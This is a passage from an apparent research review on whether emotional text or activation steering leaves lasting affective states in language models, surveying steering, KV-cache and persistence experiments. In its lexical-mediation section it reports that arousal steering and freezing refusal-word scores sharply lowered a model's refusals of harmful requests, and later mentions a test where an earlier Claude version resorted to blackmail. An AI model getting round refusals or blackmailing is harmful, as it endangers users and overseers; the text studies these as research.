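In their detailed comparisons, Ho and colleagues tested anger against no induction on four measures (two block scores, their total and the profit) for each of the 12 combinations of model and agent. Only 2 of the 48 differences were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. The table compares second-block scores for people with those for the Reflexion agents.

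| Player | Conditions | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, real cards | Happy film, sad film | 6.17 | 1.43 |
| Students, computer | Happy film, sad film | 3.55 | −1.71 |
| GPT-oss-20b | No scene, angry scene | 12.22 | 9.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | No scene, angry scene | 7.22 | 3.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No scene, angry scene | 1.78 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No scene, angry scene | 3.56 | 2.00 |

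All four models did somewhat worse after the angry scene, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one found in people, which is about 5 points. For GPT-oss-20b, a difference of 2.56 points with a p-value of .37 implies a standard error of about 2.8. The true difference would then have to be about 8 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

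Some of the other agents gave more precise results, but an agent's scores can be consistent simply because it isn't learning. Qwen2.5-7B as a ReAct agent, for example, drew equally from good and bad decks in every neutral game, so its scores barely varied. After the angry scene, the 40-card score fell in nine of the 12 combinations, rose in two and stayed the same in one. The average change was about −2 points, or one card in 40. These results are good evidence against a large general effect of anger, but not against a small one. They also don't directly contradict the human study, which compared happiness with sadness.

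### When anger made a difference

Ho and colleagues found no average effect, so they looked for narrower ones. Among the Reflexion agents, GPT-oss-20b recovered less well from a bad first block after the angry scene than without it. Qwen3-4B showed a weaker version of this pattern, and the other two models didn't clearly show it.

The researchers also split the games by whether the first draw came from a good deck. In the second block, the agent scored significantly worse under anger if the first draw was not from a good deck, but anger made no significant difference if it was. This split is more convincing than the one based on the first block, because anger could already have changed how the agent played that block. Whether the first draw was good depended largely on the model's favorite letter and on which decks the researchers had made good, so it was closer to random.

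They also fitted a model of choice to the games that GPT-oss-20b played as a Reflexion agent. The probability of choosing deck $d$ was

$$P(d) \propto \exp(\beta \mu_d + \gamma \sigma_d), \qquad \sigma_d = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_d + 1}}$$

Here $\mu_d$ is the deck's average net result so far and $n_d$ is the number of cards drawn from it. A larger $\beta$ means that past results guide choices more strongly, and a larger $\gamma$ means that the agent more strongly favours decks it has tried less. The weights resemble those in the two-machine game that GPT-3.5 played after anxious texts. Under anger, $\beta$ was lower from about round 21 to round 30, and $\gamma$ was higher between rounds 20 and 40.

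Ho and colleagues conclude that anger made agents less sensitive to penalties. But $\mu_d$ combines gains and losses, so a lower $\beta$ means a weaker response to results in general. The equation would need separate weights for gains and losses to isolate sensitivity to penalties.

The effects on exploration were larger, but their direction varied by model. As Query agents, both Qwen models tried fewer decks in the first ten rounds after an angry scene (d = −0.85 and −0.87). Qwen2.5-7B also settled into choosing the same deck three times in a row about 11 rounds earlier (p = .0003, which would survive correction for testing all 12 combinations). GPT-oss-20b, also as a Query agent, explored more and settled later. None of these changes consistently improved or worsened later play.

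A more basic problem is that the neutral agents played without any scene. Besides anger, an angry scene adds a hundred words of narrative and an exchange about feelings. Unrelated neutral text changed later answers in the revised anxiety study and the digital-twin study, so a calm scene of the same length could have changed exploration too.

### Planning in a steered agent

Steering avoids the extra text. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered models using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. To find emotional features, they gave a model the same task with different emotion labels and compared which features became active. They then steered along scales of valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (powerless to in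 control).

The agent had separate parts for making a plan, deciding whether to accept it and carrying it out, so the researchers could measure some of the process as well as the final answer. At a mildly negative valence, the agent produced usable plans 33.2% more often, in relative terms, than at neutral. At a clearly positive valence, it revised its plans 23.2% less often. Moderately high arousal reduced revision by 46.0%. The part that carried out the plan changed least.

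This resembles the human theory in some ways. Planning was better under slightly negative steering, and negative states made the agent more likely to reject a plan it already had, much as a stop signal would. But most of the measures rose and then fell as steering grew stronger. Sun and colleagues also compare neutral with the best of several steering strengths, and the best of several noisy scores will usually beat neutral even if steering has no effect.

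On a logic benchmark, replacing the emotional features with random ones reduced the variation in performance by 70.9%. This is better evidence of an emotional effect than the results from the strategic games, where random vectors changed decisions as much as emotional ones did. However, neither this test nor a repeat with a second model covered the agent's planning. The features also came from assigned emotion labels, so they may represent an instruction to act happy or sad.

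### What a model could copy

Processing style is weaker evidence of an affective state in language models than in people, because models learn style from text. Anxious writing often contains hedges, repeated checks and abrupt changes of mind, while angry writing tends to be short and certain. A model that has just produced such a passage may keep the same style in the next task, as the base models did when they reused a sentence structure. This would be priming of form, even if the next task shared no words or topic with the passage.

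Measures differ in how easily this could produce them.

| Measure | How copying could produce it |
|---|---|
| Length, hedging and stated confidence | Directly, by continuing in the same tone |
| Written checks and revised plans | Directly, since anxious text is full of second thoughts |
| Choices made after written reasoning | Through the tone of the reasoning |
| Choices made without written reasoning | Less easily, because there is no prose to imitate |
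| Reversal of a mood effect when the active style changes | Least easily |

Most measures of care belong in the first two rows. These include the agent's replanning rate, although steering at least removes the emotional passage that the agent might copy. Reflexion's conditional effects belong in the third row, because an angry tone in the strategy notes could make the agent keep a bad plan.

The Query agent's exploration is less open to copying from the story. Its answer can be a single letter, and an angry story has no obvious connection with how many decks to try. If an experimenter also forbids hidden reasoning and reads the probability of each letter directly, the model has very little style to copy. But a model may have learned that angry people act rashly, so this measure guards better against copying a story's form than against copying a character's manner. The Qwen models and GPT-oss-20b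 also moved in opposite directions on this measure. Feedback on different default styles could explain that, but so could differences in how the models respond to any added text, and Ho and colleagues did not measure the default styles.

A better test would cross mood with style. Each run would begin with an exercise that makes either a broad or a detailed approach dominant, with half the runs assigned to each. The model would then read a happy or sad passage, matched in form, before matching shapes described in neutral words and answering with one letter. Copying predicts that each passage pushes the answers the same way after either exercise, while the feedback theory predicts that the effect of mood reverses between exercises. A reversal would show up in both probabilities and log-odds, since converting one to the other never changes which of two conditions has the higher score.

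## Does anything carry over when the visible words are identical?

To test whether emotional text leaves anything behind besides its words, researchers can compare two conversations that match word for word but differ in the stored keys and values. Such a mismatch doesn't occur in ordinary use, because a model computes the same results each time it processes the same tokens. Berg and Kaiser used steering to create one in experiments they released in September 2026 and revised in November.

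### Two zones and a choice

Each conversation uses two initially meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", drawn at random from a list of twelve. Over 12 turns the model visits each zone six times, and each time the prompt asks for a few sentences about its current experience there. The researchers steer the model with their valence vector, which points from bad states to good ones, during visits to one zone but not the other. They then turn steering off and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in.

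The outcome is a choice margin,

$$m(c) = \log p_S(c) - \log p_U(c)$$

where $p_S$ and $p_U$ are the probabilities of naming the steered and unsteered zones, and $c$ is the KV cache the model uses when it answers. A positive margin favors the steered zone. Chance decides which label gets the steering, so without steering the margin should average zero.

Steering also changes what the model writes. Under positive steering, the open model OLMo-2-32B set one zone among "towering trees and lush greenery". Under negative steering, it wrote of air "thick with dread". These descriptions remain in the context, so the model could choose the nicer-sounding zone just by rereading them. To measure how much the words contribute, Berg and Kaiser ran each finished transcript through the model again without steering, which gave a second cache for the same text. If $d$ is the steering dose, the two routes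 are

$$\text{text channel: } m(c_{\text{uns}}(d)) \qquad \text{hidden-state channel: } m(c_{\text{orig}}(d)) - m(c_{\text{uns}}(d))$$

Here $c_{\text{orig}}$ is the original cache and $c_{\text{uns}}$ is the unsteered one. The text channel is the effect of the words alone, and the hidden-state channel is whatever the original cache adds.

The words in that comparison still came from a steered model, which might, for example, prefer a zone whose description matches its hidden state. A fixed-text version therefore had the model write all 12 descriptions without steering. The researchers ran the model on this same transcript at several steering doses, steering only the turns about one zone. The words were identical at every dose, and steering was off when the model chose.

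In one of these conversations, OLMo had described Zone W6 as a set of cozy rooms and Zone H0 as something like a laboratory. Its margin for W6 was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 after positive steering of the W6 turns. If the two labels were the only possible answers, the probability of W6 would rise from about 86% to 97%. The model named W6 both times, so its answer alone would have shown no effect.

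### Results in seven models

Both channels affected OLMo's choices. Its choices shifted more towards the steered zone as the steering became more positive. The hidden-state effect was about as large with fixed text as with text written under steering. The table compares the seven models in the fixed-text version.

| Model | Hidden-state effect on choice | Verbatim recall under stronger steering |
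|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | Clear | Stable |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Clear | Stable |
| Qwen3-14B | Clear | Stable |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Clear | Stable |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Clear | Worse |
| Qwen3-32B | Not clear | Stable |
| Gemma-3-27B | Not clear | Worse |

Gemma tended to avoid the steered zone as the dose grew, whether the steering was positive or negative. It also reacted strongly to random vectors, so steering may simply have disrupted its behavior.

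For the recall test, the researchers asked each model to reproduce, word for word, its first passage about a zone. Accuracy stayed high in most models, although some, especially Qwen2.5-32B, often reproduced a later passage about the same zone instead. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the cache stores what a passage says separately from its emotional coloring. They compare this to patients with amygdala damage, who can lose emotional learning but keep factual memory, and patients with hippocampal damage, who can show the reverse. The recall result makes it unlikely that steering scrambled the text. But it doesn't show that the meaning was unaffected, because a model can copy a passage accurately and still interpret it as describing a nicer place.

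At full strength, the added vector was between 15% and 70% as long as a typical activation, depending on the model. An ordinary sad story may well cause a much smaller change. The researchers tried weaker steering in three models and still detected an effect at one thirty-second of full strength, which for OLMo is about 1% of the length of a typical activation. One full-strength exposure usually had more effect than six exposures at a sixth of the strength.

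### What the controls rule out

Berg and Kaiser tested whether steering works by making a zone's name more prominent, so that the model is more likely to output it. They asked which zone the model would rather avoid. Prominence would make a positively steered zone a more likely answer to this question too. Instead, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it under the original question.

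They also mismatched the words and the cache by taking descriptions written under positive steering and reprocessing them with negative steering, or the other way round. This could reverse the model's preference, so a nice description did not always outweigh a hidden state with the opposite sign.

Even without descriptions, when each visit consisted only of the zone's label and an empty reply, positive steering still favored the steered zone in all seven models. In every model except Gemma, the effect was larger than with any of 24 random vectors of the same length.

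In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the effect carried by the cache came from the keys, which determine how much attention each earlier token receives. In Qwen3-14B, most came from the values, which determine what information attention retrieves from those tokens, and in OLMo both contributed. Changing the keys could produce the effect by making the model rely more or less on its own mildly cheerful descriptions. The empty-reply result shows that this can't be the only mechanism, since there were no descriptions to reweight.

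Because random vectors have no obvious meaning, Berg and Kaiser also built three vectors for meaningful contrasts, which were indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. In the five models with a clear effect, these moved choices less than the valence vector did. Some pushed the model in the same direction whether the researchers added or subtracted them, which is what a general aversion to being steered would produce. But a model has little reason to prefer a zone because it is large or indoors, so these controls show that a concept's content matters, but not that the content has to be emotional.

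### Steering someone else's visit

The November version adds prompts in which a character called Maya, rather than the model, visits the zones. The researchers steer the model during the passages about her visits, and the model then chooses a zone for itself. On a measure that combines the "continue" and "avoid" questions, steering during Maya's visits affected the model's choice 1.08 times as much as steering during its own visits in OLMo, 1.01 times as much in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 times as much in Llama.

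The ratios depended on the wording. With the "continue" question alone, they ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. When the prompt said the model would be sent to one of the zones, they ranged from 0.69 to 1.20 on the combined measure. In conversations that mixed both visitors, steering Maya's visits had 88% (OLMo) and 80% (Qwen2.5) of the effect of steering the model's own visits. So the model's own visits may have a slightly larger effect in some settings, but most of the effect doesn't depend on whose visit it was.

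The researchers also asked the model to predict which zone Sam, who had never visited either, would choose. Steering shifted these predictions too. Berg and Kaiser conclude that choice follows the valence attached to a zone, largely regardless of who visits it, and that nobody yet knows whether any valence representation belongs exclusively to the model.

The affective-state explanation could still account for this result, because steering changes the model's activations whether or not the text is about Maya. If steering puts the model in a bad state, the model would also be in that state during her visits. Similarly, someone who feels ill while hearing about a restaurant may avoid it later, and might even expect other people to dislike it. But we would also expect the result if steering simply marks a zone as unpleasant, since the zone would then be unpleasant for Maya, Sam and the model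 alike.

### When the effect appears in training

OLMo's developers have released versions from several stages of its training, so Berg and Kaiser had each version process the same transcripts to find the stage at which the effect appears. Both channels were small in the base model. They grew after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Most of the growth came during direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to train the model to make the preferred one more probable.

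The valence vector barely changed. Vectors built separately at each stage had cosine similarities above 0.995, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers infer that preference training taught the model to act on a representation of good and bad that it already had.

But the text channel was also small in the base model, so its choices hardly depended even on the descriptions it could reread. Training may therefore have partly improved the model's ability to answer questions like this from context, rather than strengthening a specific link between hidden valence and choice.

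### A state or a stored concept

Berg and Kaiser argue that the models meet several of researchers' criteria for identifying good and bad states in animals. A hidden state changes choices in proportion to its strength, its sign determines the direction of the change, and the model learns this connection through training. When OLMo had a tool for removing steering, it removed negative steering far more often than it removed positive steering (4% to 5% of turns) or random vectors (about 7%). It didn't clearly seek positive steering, which it switched on in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when it had experienced no steering. The removal test covered one model and did not separate effects carried by the text from those carried by the hidden state.

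They anticipate the reply that preference training merely taught the model to associate positive representations with preferred outputs. They accept this account, but point out that we explain reinforcement in animals the same way without concluding that animals' states don't matter to them. They do not claim that the models experience anything.

A skeptic can accept all of these results and still explain them by semantic priming. The valence vector came from emotional passages, so it must contain the concepts they share, such as things going well or badly. Adding it while the model processes "Zone K7" may store the concept of pleasantness alongside that label. When the model processes the label again, attention retrieves the concept, and a model trained to give preferred answers picks the zone associated with pleasantness. The concept can affect the choice without appearing in the text,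 so semantic priming can explain the fixed-text effect even though rereading emotional words cannot.

A cache can hold a concept in this way. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B towards one of nine concepts while it processed a fixed exchange. They then turned steering off and asked the model which concept they had injected. With the best of 24 prompts, the model's prediction, read from a layer near the output, was correct 99.9% of the time for programming, 89% for death and 86% for truth, but never for cats or bread. Programming is not an emotion, so a hidden trace that affects later answers need not be affective.

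The trace was also easy to miss. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model whether they had injected a concept, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. After they added a document explaining how a model could detect an injection, the figures were 39.9% and 0.8%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect on the answer. But some of the injection's influence was not specific to this question, since it also changed answers to unrelated questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points.

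Sofroniew and colleagues found a related effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where one option took on a good or bad value while the visible words stayed the same. They steered only the words that named an activity, then asked the model to choose between activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's Elo score by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. An option with a 212-point lead would win about 77% of its comparisons.

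Such attachments differ from a mood. Suppose steering makes the steered zone more attractive by $a$ and also leaves a general mood that changes the attractiveness of both zones by $g$. The margin is then

$$m = (a + g) - g = a$$

The zone experiment can detect something like a person's dislike of the café where they once got bad news, but not a bad mood that affects everything they do afterwards, because such a mood cancels out. The choice is also about the zone itself, so it doesn't show spillover to an unrelated task. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that they tested only meaningless labels and suggest trying other tasks and outcomes.

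The results meet part of the requirement for an affective state, because the cache influences a later choice in a way that the words don't account for. They show that the cache can carry valence, but it is still unclear whether an emotional story puts valence there and whether it then affects unrelated tasks.

### Words that already carry emotional tone

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that steered the planning agent, propose an explanation based on the answer rather than the cache. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, they call it lexical mediation. On their account, emotion steering changes behavior because the words a model needs for that behavior already have an emotional tone. Refusals, for instance, tend to use "can't" and "sorry", which lie towards the unpleasant, calm end of the model's emotional space. Helpful answers begin with words such as "Here"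 and "Yes", which lie towards the pleasant end. Steering makes one group of words more probable and the other less probable, and the rest of the answer follows from the words the model produces.

They tested this by steering Llama-3.1-8B along an arousal axis while it answered harmful requests. The model refused 86.5% of them without steering, 93.5% when steered towards calm and 59.5% when steered towards excitement. Steering towards calm raised the log-odds of starting with a refusal word rather than a compliance word by 5.2, and steering towards excitement lowered them by 5.6. "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of the model's refusals and in none of its compliant answers, so a shift in a few words could plausibly change the whole response.

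They then froze the scores of 21 such words at their values for the first position in the answer, so the model could not update them as it wrote. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0% without steering, and from 90.0% to 44.0% under mild steering towards refusal. Freezing the scores of 21 random words made no difference. The chosen words clearly matter for refusing, but steering may not work only through them, because the gap between steered and unsteered refusals grew from 3.5 points to 18 when their scores were frozen. The frozen scores may already have included the effect of steering on the first word, which would explain some of the increase. Sun and colleagues don't claim that lexical mediation is the only mechanism.

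The account may also apply to ordinary emotional prompts. Negative emotional sentences placed before requests all moved the model's activations towards the unpleasant, calm region, and the sentence that caused the largest shift increased refusals by 30%. This form of spillover requires only a connection between the tone of the prompt and the tone of the likely answers.

Lexical mediation fits Berg and Kaiser's text channel well, since steering there changes the words the model writes and those words change its choice. It can't explain the fixed-text effect, because steering was off at the time of the choice and neither "Zone K7" nor "Zone M2" has an emotional tone that would make it more likely. Experiments on emotional spillover could also use neutral labels. If the possible answers to a gamble are "safe" and "risky", fear may directly make one of those words more likely, which randomly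 assigned letters would prevent.

### Emotion directions and plain sentiment

A vector that separates good states from bad ones may capture only valence (positive or negative). *Negative Before Positive*, a 2026 conference paper, held the topic of a text fixed while switching its valence and found opposite internal responses. Models therefore represent valence as distinct from topic. But text can have valence without involving emotion, as in a product review that says "the battery died after a week."

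Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, compared representations of emotion and sentiment in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They built eight emotion directions, including joy, anger and fear, from texts labeled with emotions. They then subtracted the average of the four negative directions from the average of the four positive ones to get an emotion-based valence direction. They built a separate sentiment direction from film reviews or tweets labeled only as positive or negative.

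The space spanned by the emotion directions contained between 41% and 67% of the sentiment direction's squared length, compared with about 1% or less for random spaces of the same size. The researchers then steered the models as the models classified texts as positive or negative. The table shows how much the log-probability margin between the two labels changed at the strongest setting, after patterns common in neutral text were removed from the emotion directions.

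| Model and texts | Emotion-based valence | Sentiment | Largest of 50 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, film reviews | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.22 |
| 3B, film reviews | 1.21 | 2.33 | 0.47 |
| 0.5B, tweets | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 3B, tweets | 1.21 | 1.31 | 0.59 |

Plain sentiment had the larger effect every time, but its direction came from the same kind of text that the models were classifying, which gave it an advantage. On tweets, the two effects were nearly equal.

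Khan and colleagues also removed the emotion directions from the models' activations. For tweets, this lowered accuracy by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger one, while removing random directions lowered it by less than a point. Most of this difference arose because removing the emotion directions altered the activations more. When the two kinds of removal were scaled to alter the activations equally, removing emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing random ones. For film reviews, the extra losses were even smaller and were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Khan and colleagues conclude that the results don't establish a "uniquely emotional mechanism".

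This is a limited test of what emotion directions do, because the models were small and classifying sentiment is the task for which plain sentiment should matter most. Choices between zones might depend on something that reviews don't capture. Repeating the fixed-text experiment with a sentiment direction built from unemotional product reviews would help test this. If that direction moved choices as much as Berg and Kaiser's vector does, a stored judgment of good or bad would be enough to explain the hidden-state effect. A much smaller shift at the same strength would mean that the emotional content of the passages also contributes.

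## How long does the effect last, and what interrupts it?

Steering still influenced the choices of Berg and Kaiser's models after it had ended, but the last steered visit could come as little as a turn or two before the choice. We expect a mood to last longer than that. In people, how long an effect lasts is some evidence of what caused it, though less reliable evidence than it seems. Duration is even harder to interpret in a language model, because the emotional text normally stays in the context.

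### Seconds, minutes and hours

The word priming that Buchanan and colleagues measured only had to last from one word to the next, about a second. An unrelated word in between usually weakens it. Srull and Wyer reported a much longer-lasting effect for trait concepts. In their 1979 experiments, some participants judged Donald immediately after unscrambling the hostile sentences, some an hour later and some the next day. The effect was weaker after a day but still present. However, the large replications found almost no effect even without a delay, so there is little reason to trust the 24-hour result.

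Induced moods last for minutes. According to *Inducing Sadness and Anxiousness through Visual Media*, sadness and anxiousness drop quickly in the first two minutes after the induction, then slowly return to baseline. A logarithmic curve described this decline best. On a simple curve of that kind, a mood fades as much between minutes 2 and 4 as between minutes 4 and 8. Unpleasantness outlasted arousal, and film clips worked better than a slide show. These results come mainly from self-reports, which the physiological measures did not fully confirm.

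Experimenters therefore have to keep the later task short or renew the mood. *Positive mood enhances accessibility of unrelated concepts in the first language* used 32 fragments from 16 animated films, each 45 seconds long and 24 minutes in all, to maintain a good mood in one block and a bad mood in another.

Other researchers insert a filler task to see how much of the mood remains afterward. In *Sex Hormones Are Associated With Rumination and Interact With Emotion Regulation Strategy*, women watched eight minutes of *Dead Poets Society* or *My Girl*, spent two minutes writing about what they had thought and felt, and then rated 22 neutral pictures for five minutes. Only the picture task was neutral filler, because the writing made participants think about the film again and may have prolonged their sadness.

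### When the feeling outlasts the memory

In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) found that a mood can outlast the memory of its cause. They showed sad films to a small group of patients with severe amnesia from damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The patients still felt sad well after they had forgotten the facts of the films. Happy films gave similar results.

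If the films had made the patients sad only by giving them sad scenes to think about, the sadness should have faded as they forgot the scenes. The fact that it didn't is good evidence against priming by remembered content, but weaker evidence against priming in general, which doesn't require anyone to remember the prime. *Like a rolling stone*, a paper on psychotherapy with amnesic patients, notes that such patients seem to keep several implicit forms of memory, so an idea of sadness could have stayed active in them without any recollection of the film. But it would have had to stay active for minutes, and ordinary word priming barely lasts a few seconds. Bower's theory allows for this, since the sadness node stays active as long as the person is sad, but then the theory already includes a lasting mood.

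A much older case looks similar but needs a different explanation. The psychologist Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and shook hands with an amnesic patient. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* recounts that she was later reluctant to shake his hand, though she had no specific memory of the pinprick. She had learned that one particular thing was unpleasant, and this knowledge affected her when the hand reappeared, which could have happened without a bad mood lasting all that time. Berg and Kaiser's zones are more like the hand in this case than like the sad films.

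### Distance instead of time

Nothing fades in a transformer just because time passes. If a user returns to a conversation after a week, the model works from the same text and the same keys and values as before. As a conversation gets longer, though, more text competes for attention.

The attention formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a story has $n$ tokens, the filler after it has $m$, and the story's keys match the current query better by $\delta$, the difference in the scores that go into the exponential. Leaving aside all other text, the story's share of the attention is

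$$\frac{n e^{\delta}}{n e^{\delta} + m}$$

When 3,000 tokens of filler follow a 300-token story, the story receives about 9% of an attention head's attention if the two match equally well ($\delta = 0$). With $\delta = 3$, it receives about 67%. A head that responds to emotional material can therefore still attend strongly to the story after a long stretch of filler, while another head barely attends to it.

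A lasting effect is therefore not evidence of a lasting state, because the model may be rereading the story each time. The effect may also fade because the story has become a smaller part of what the model attends to, rather than because a state has decayed.

When GPT-oss-20b played the card game as a Reflexion agent, anger weakened its response to past results only from about round 21 to round 30. If anger had worked like a human mood, its effect should have been strongest at the start and then faded. The delay may be partly because the agent has few past results to respond to in the first rounds. The agent also kept rewriting its own strategy notes, which could have carried the anger forward in words.

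### Filler, competing emotion and deletion

An experimenter can interrupt the effect by adding neutral text, adding text with a different emotion, or removing the story. There are two ways to remove the story. One is to delete it and have the model reprocess all the later text. The other is to delete only the story's keys and values and keep those of the later text, which the model computed while the story was still there.

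| Interruption | Semantic priming | Affective state | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler | The effect shrinks, but returns if a task touches the story's themes | The effect continues on unrelated tasks | The effect lasts while the same character is speaking |
| Opposite emotion | Each task follows whichever text is closer to it in meaning | The newer emotion offsets the older one on every task | The character's feelings develop with the plot, for example from fear to relief |
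| Story deleted, later text reprocessed | No effect, unless the later text carries it | Same | Same |
| Story deleted, later keys and values kept | Any remaining effect is on related tasks | Some effect may remain on unrelated tasks | Some effect may remain if the model still treats the speaker as frightened |

Neutral filler is the weakest of these tests. Its length and topic can both affect the result, and the affective-state explanation doesn't predict how many tokens a mood should last. Filler that the model writes itself is an even weaker test, because it may continue the story's tone.

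A second text with a competing emotion is more informative if the later tasks cover different topics. If a model reads a story about a fire and then a cheerful one about a wedding, priming from the fire story should still affect its answer to a question about smoke alarms, while a general state should have changed for every task. The relaxation texts given to GPT-4 after trauma stories also introduced a competing emotion, but the only later task was the anxiety questionnaire, for which all the explanations predict a partial recovery.

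Deleting the whole story and reprocessing the remaining text can't separate the explanations, because a model with the same parameters and the same remaining tokens computes the same thing as if the story had never existed. If the effect survives, the remaining text must be causing it. Berg and Kaiser relied on this to isolate their text channel.

Deleting the story's keys and values but keeping those of later tokens comes closest to the amnesia study. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes how the later tokens could hold a trace of the story. When researchers add a vector to one sentence at a given layer, attention in the layers above can carry the change to every later token. An emotional sentence could influence neutral filler in the same way. If the model then made cautious choices but could no longer say what the story was about, it would resemble the patients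 who stayed sad after forgetting the film. The resemblance would be incomplete, because the later tokens might have stored the concept of fear without the plot. The experiment would also need a control that deletes a neutral story in the same way, since removing part of the cache could by itself change the model's choices.

### How local Claude's emotion representations are

The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 show in the most detail how an emotional pattern changes over the course of a text. Sofroniew and colleagues compared prompts about a marriage that had been "hard" or "good". In the late layers, the difference in the emotional pattern peaked at "throwing", near the start of the sentence about the party, and continued at a low level until it rose again just before the reply. The early layers showed little difference once the wording became identical.

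A change of speaker interrupts the pattern more sharply. The researchers wrote eight messages to which a good assistant would respond with a different emotion from the user's, such as an excited account of putting all one's retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Activity along the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message barely correlated with activity at the last token before the reply (r = 0.11). Because the messages were chosen for this mismatch, a low correlation was likely, and it can't be used as an estimate for ordinary conversation. Activity at that last token predicted the emotional content of the reply's first 20 tokens better than activity at the end of the user's message (r = 0.87 against 0.59). Before replying, the model seems to represent the emotion of what it is about to write instead of carrying over the emotion of what it has just read.

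Emotional patterns also subsided within longer transcripts. The "angry" vector was active while the model considered a request to get more money out of young, low-income players of a mobile game, but much less active by the time it finished refusing and asked whether it could help with something else. In a test where an earlier version of the model resorted to blackmail, the "desperate" vector was highly active as the model made its decision, then fell when it turned to an email praising its work. The researchers picked these transcripts from those with the strongest activity, so they illustrate how an emotion can subside but don't establish how long one typically lasts.

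The model stores an emotion and reactivates it when the text mentions the person who felt it, rather than keeping it active throughout. In 16 short texts, one person felt one emotion, another person felt a different one, and a later sentence mentioned both. At each of these later mentions, that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. Neither emotion was very active in the early layers.

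### The search for a chronic state

Emotion vectors built from stories might be unsuited to detecting a mood that persists in the background, so Sofroniew and colleagues also trained their classifier for unexpressed emotions, which covered 15 emotions. Each dialogue began with a description of a character's emotional state, and the five kinds of dialogue differed in how much of that state the character revealed in words.

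| Dialogue | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The character expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| The character hides it | 76.0% |
| Unexpressed, on a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Unexpressed, while writing a story | 76.0% |
| Unexpressed, while discussing other people | 82.6% |

The neutral topic is the closest condition here to spillover, and accuracy there was by far the lowest, though still almost six times chance. In the other two unexpressed conditions, the emotion may have come through in the plot of the story or the remarks about other people. Even the neutral-topic result can be explained without an affective state, since the model could have attended back to the opening description.

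The researchers distrusted the classifier because it responded most to unemotional passages in natural documents. That reason isn't quite decisive, since a detector of background moods should respond to some neutral sentences if something earlier had established the mood. But the classifier's activity on natural documents was also very low overall, which is harder to reconcile with a state that is always present and easy to read.

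### Signals hundreds of tokens later

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, measured how long a user's emotion stays detectable while a model replies. They gave Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B emotional messages in the style of Reddit comments and let each model write up to 512 tokens. They then used a small classifier to predict the original message's emotion from the model's activations at a single point in the reply and that point's distance into the reply. They tested distances from 0 to 400 tokens.

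The signal weakened with distance. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded much sooner. Disgust also faded quickly, although the classifiers could barely distinguish it from anger in the models' final layers.

The models rarely replied angrily to angry messages, so their own writing probably doesn't explain why the signal for anger lasted longer than the signal for joy. In another of Zhang and Zhong's experiments, which gave the models no special instructions, a judge model rated only 18% of Qwen's replies to angry messages and 16% of Llama's as angry. It rated 81% and 58% of their replies to joyful messages as joyful. Zhang and Zhong suggest that an assistant keeps up a calming or sympathetic tone for a long time with an upset user, but acknowledges good news briefly and moves on.

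On that account, the classifier may be detecting a soothing reply and predicting from it that the user was angry. It could do so even if only the reply's own words carried the information. A second classifier trained only on those words would show how much the activations add. The replies were also about the emotional messages, which stayed in the context throughout, so we would expect a lasting signal from a model that keeps answering the user.

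Steering a model briefly avoids putting an emotional message in its context. According to Berg and Kaiser, an April 2026 study by Sauers and others, *Persistence and introspection of emotion features*, found that short steering interventions can leave emotion-related traces in the activations hundreds of tokens later. How much this means depends on what the model wrote in between, because if steering made its first sentence gloomy, every later sentence could take its tone from that one.

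*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) raises the same question about steering in general. Steering only the beginning of an answer, sometimes a single token, often produced much of the effect of steering the whole answer. It could also influence the format of a final answer after a stretch of reasoning. The paper leaves open whether the brief change alters a lasting internal state or works through the text the model then writes. Berg and Kaiser's fixed-text experiment shows that a trace can persist even when the text doesn't carry it, but the conversations were short, with replies of at most 70 tokens.

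Within a single pass through the layers, a steering vector's effect seems to depend until late in the network on the vector itself, which the residual stream carries from layer to layer. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), researchers added a vector at one layer of a Qwen or Llama model and subtracted the same vector at a later layer. If the model had already converted the vector into another form, the effect on the answer should have remained. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector eliminated the task-specific effect until around blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. These were word tasks without emotion, and persistence across layers is not the same as persistence across tokens, but the result is a reason not to assume that brief steering starts a self-sustaining process.

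Asking the model whether it still notices anything would not establish how long the effect lasts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) points out that the effects of steering may persist without the model recognizing them, and other steering experiments have found states that changed models' behavior but that the models almost never reported.

### Does a state that attention rebuilds count as persistent?

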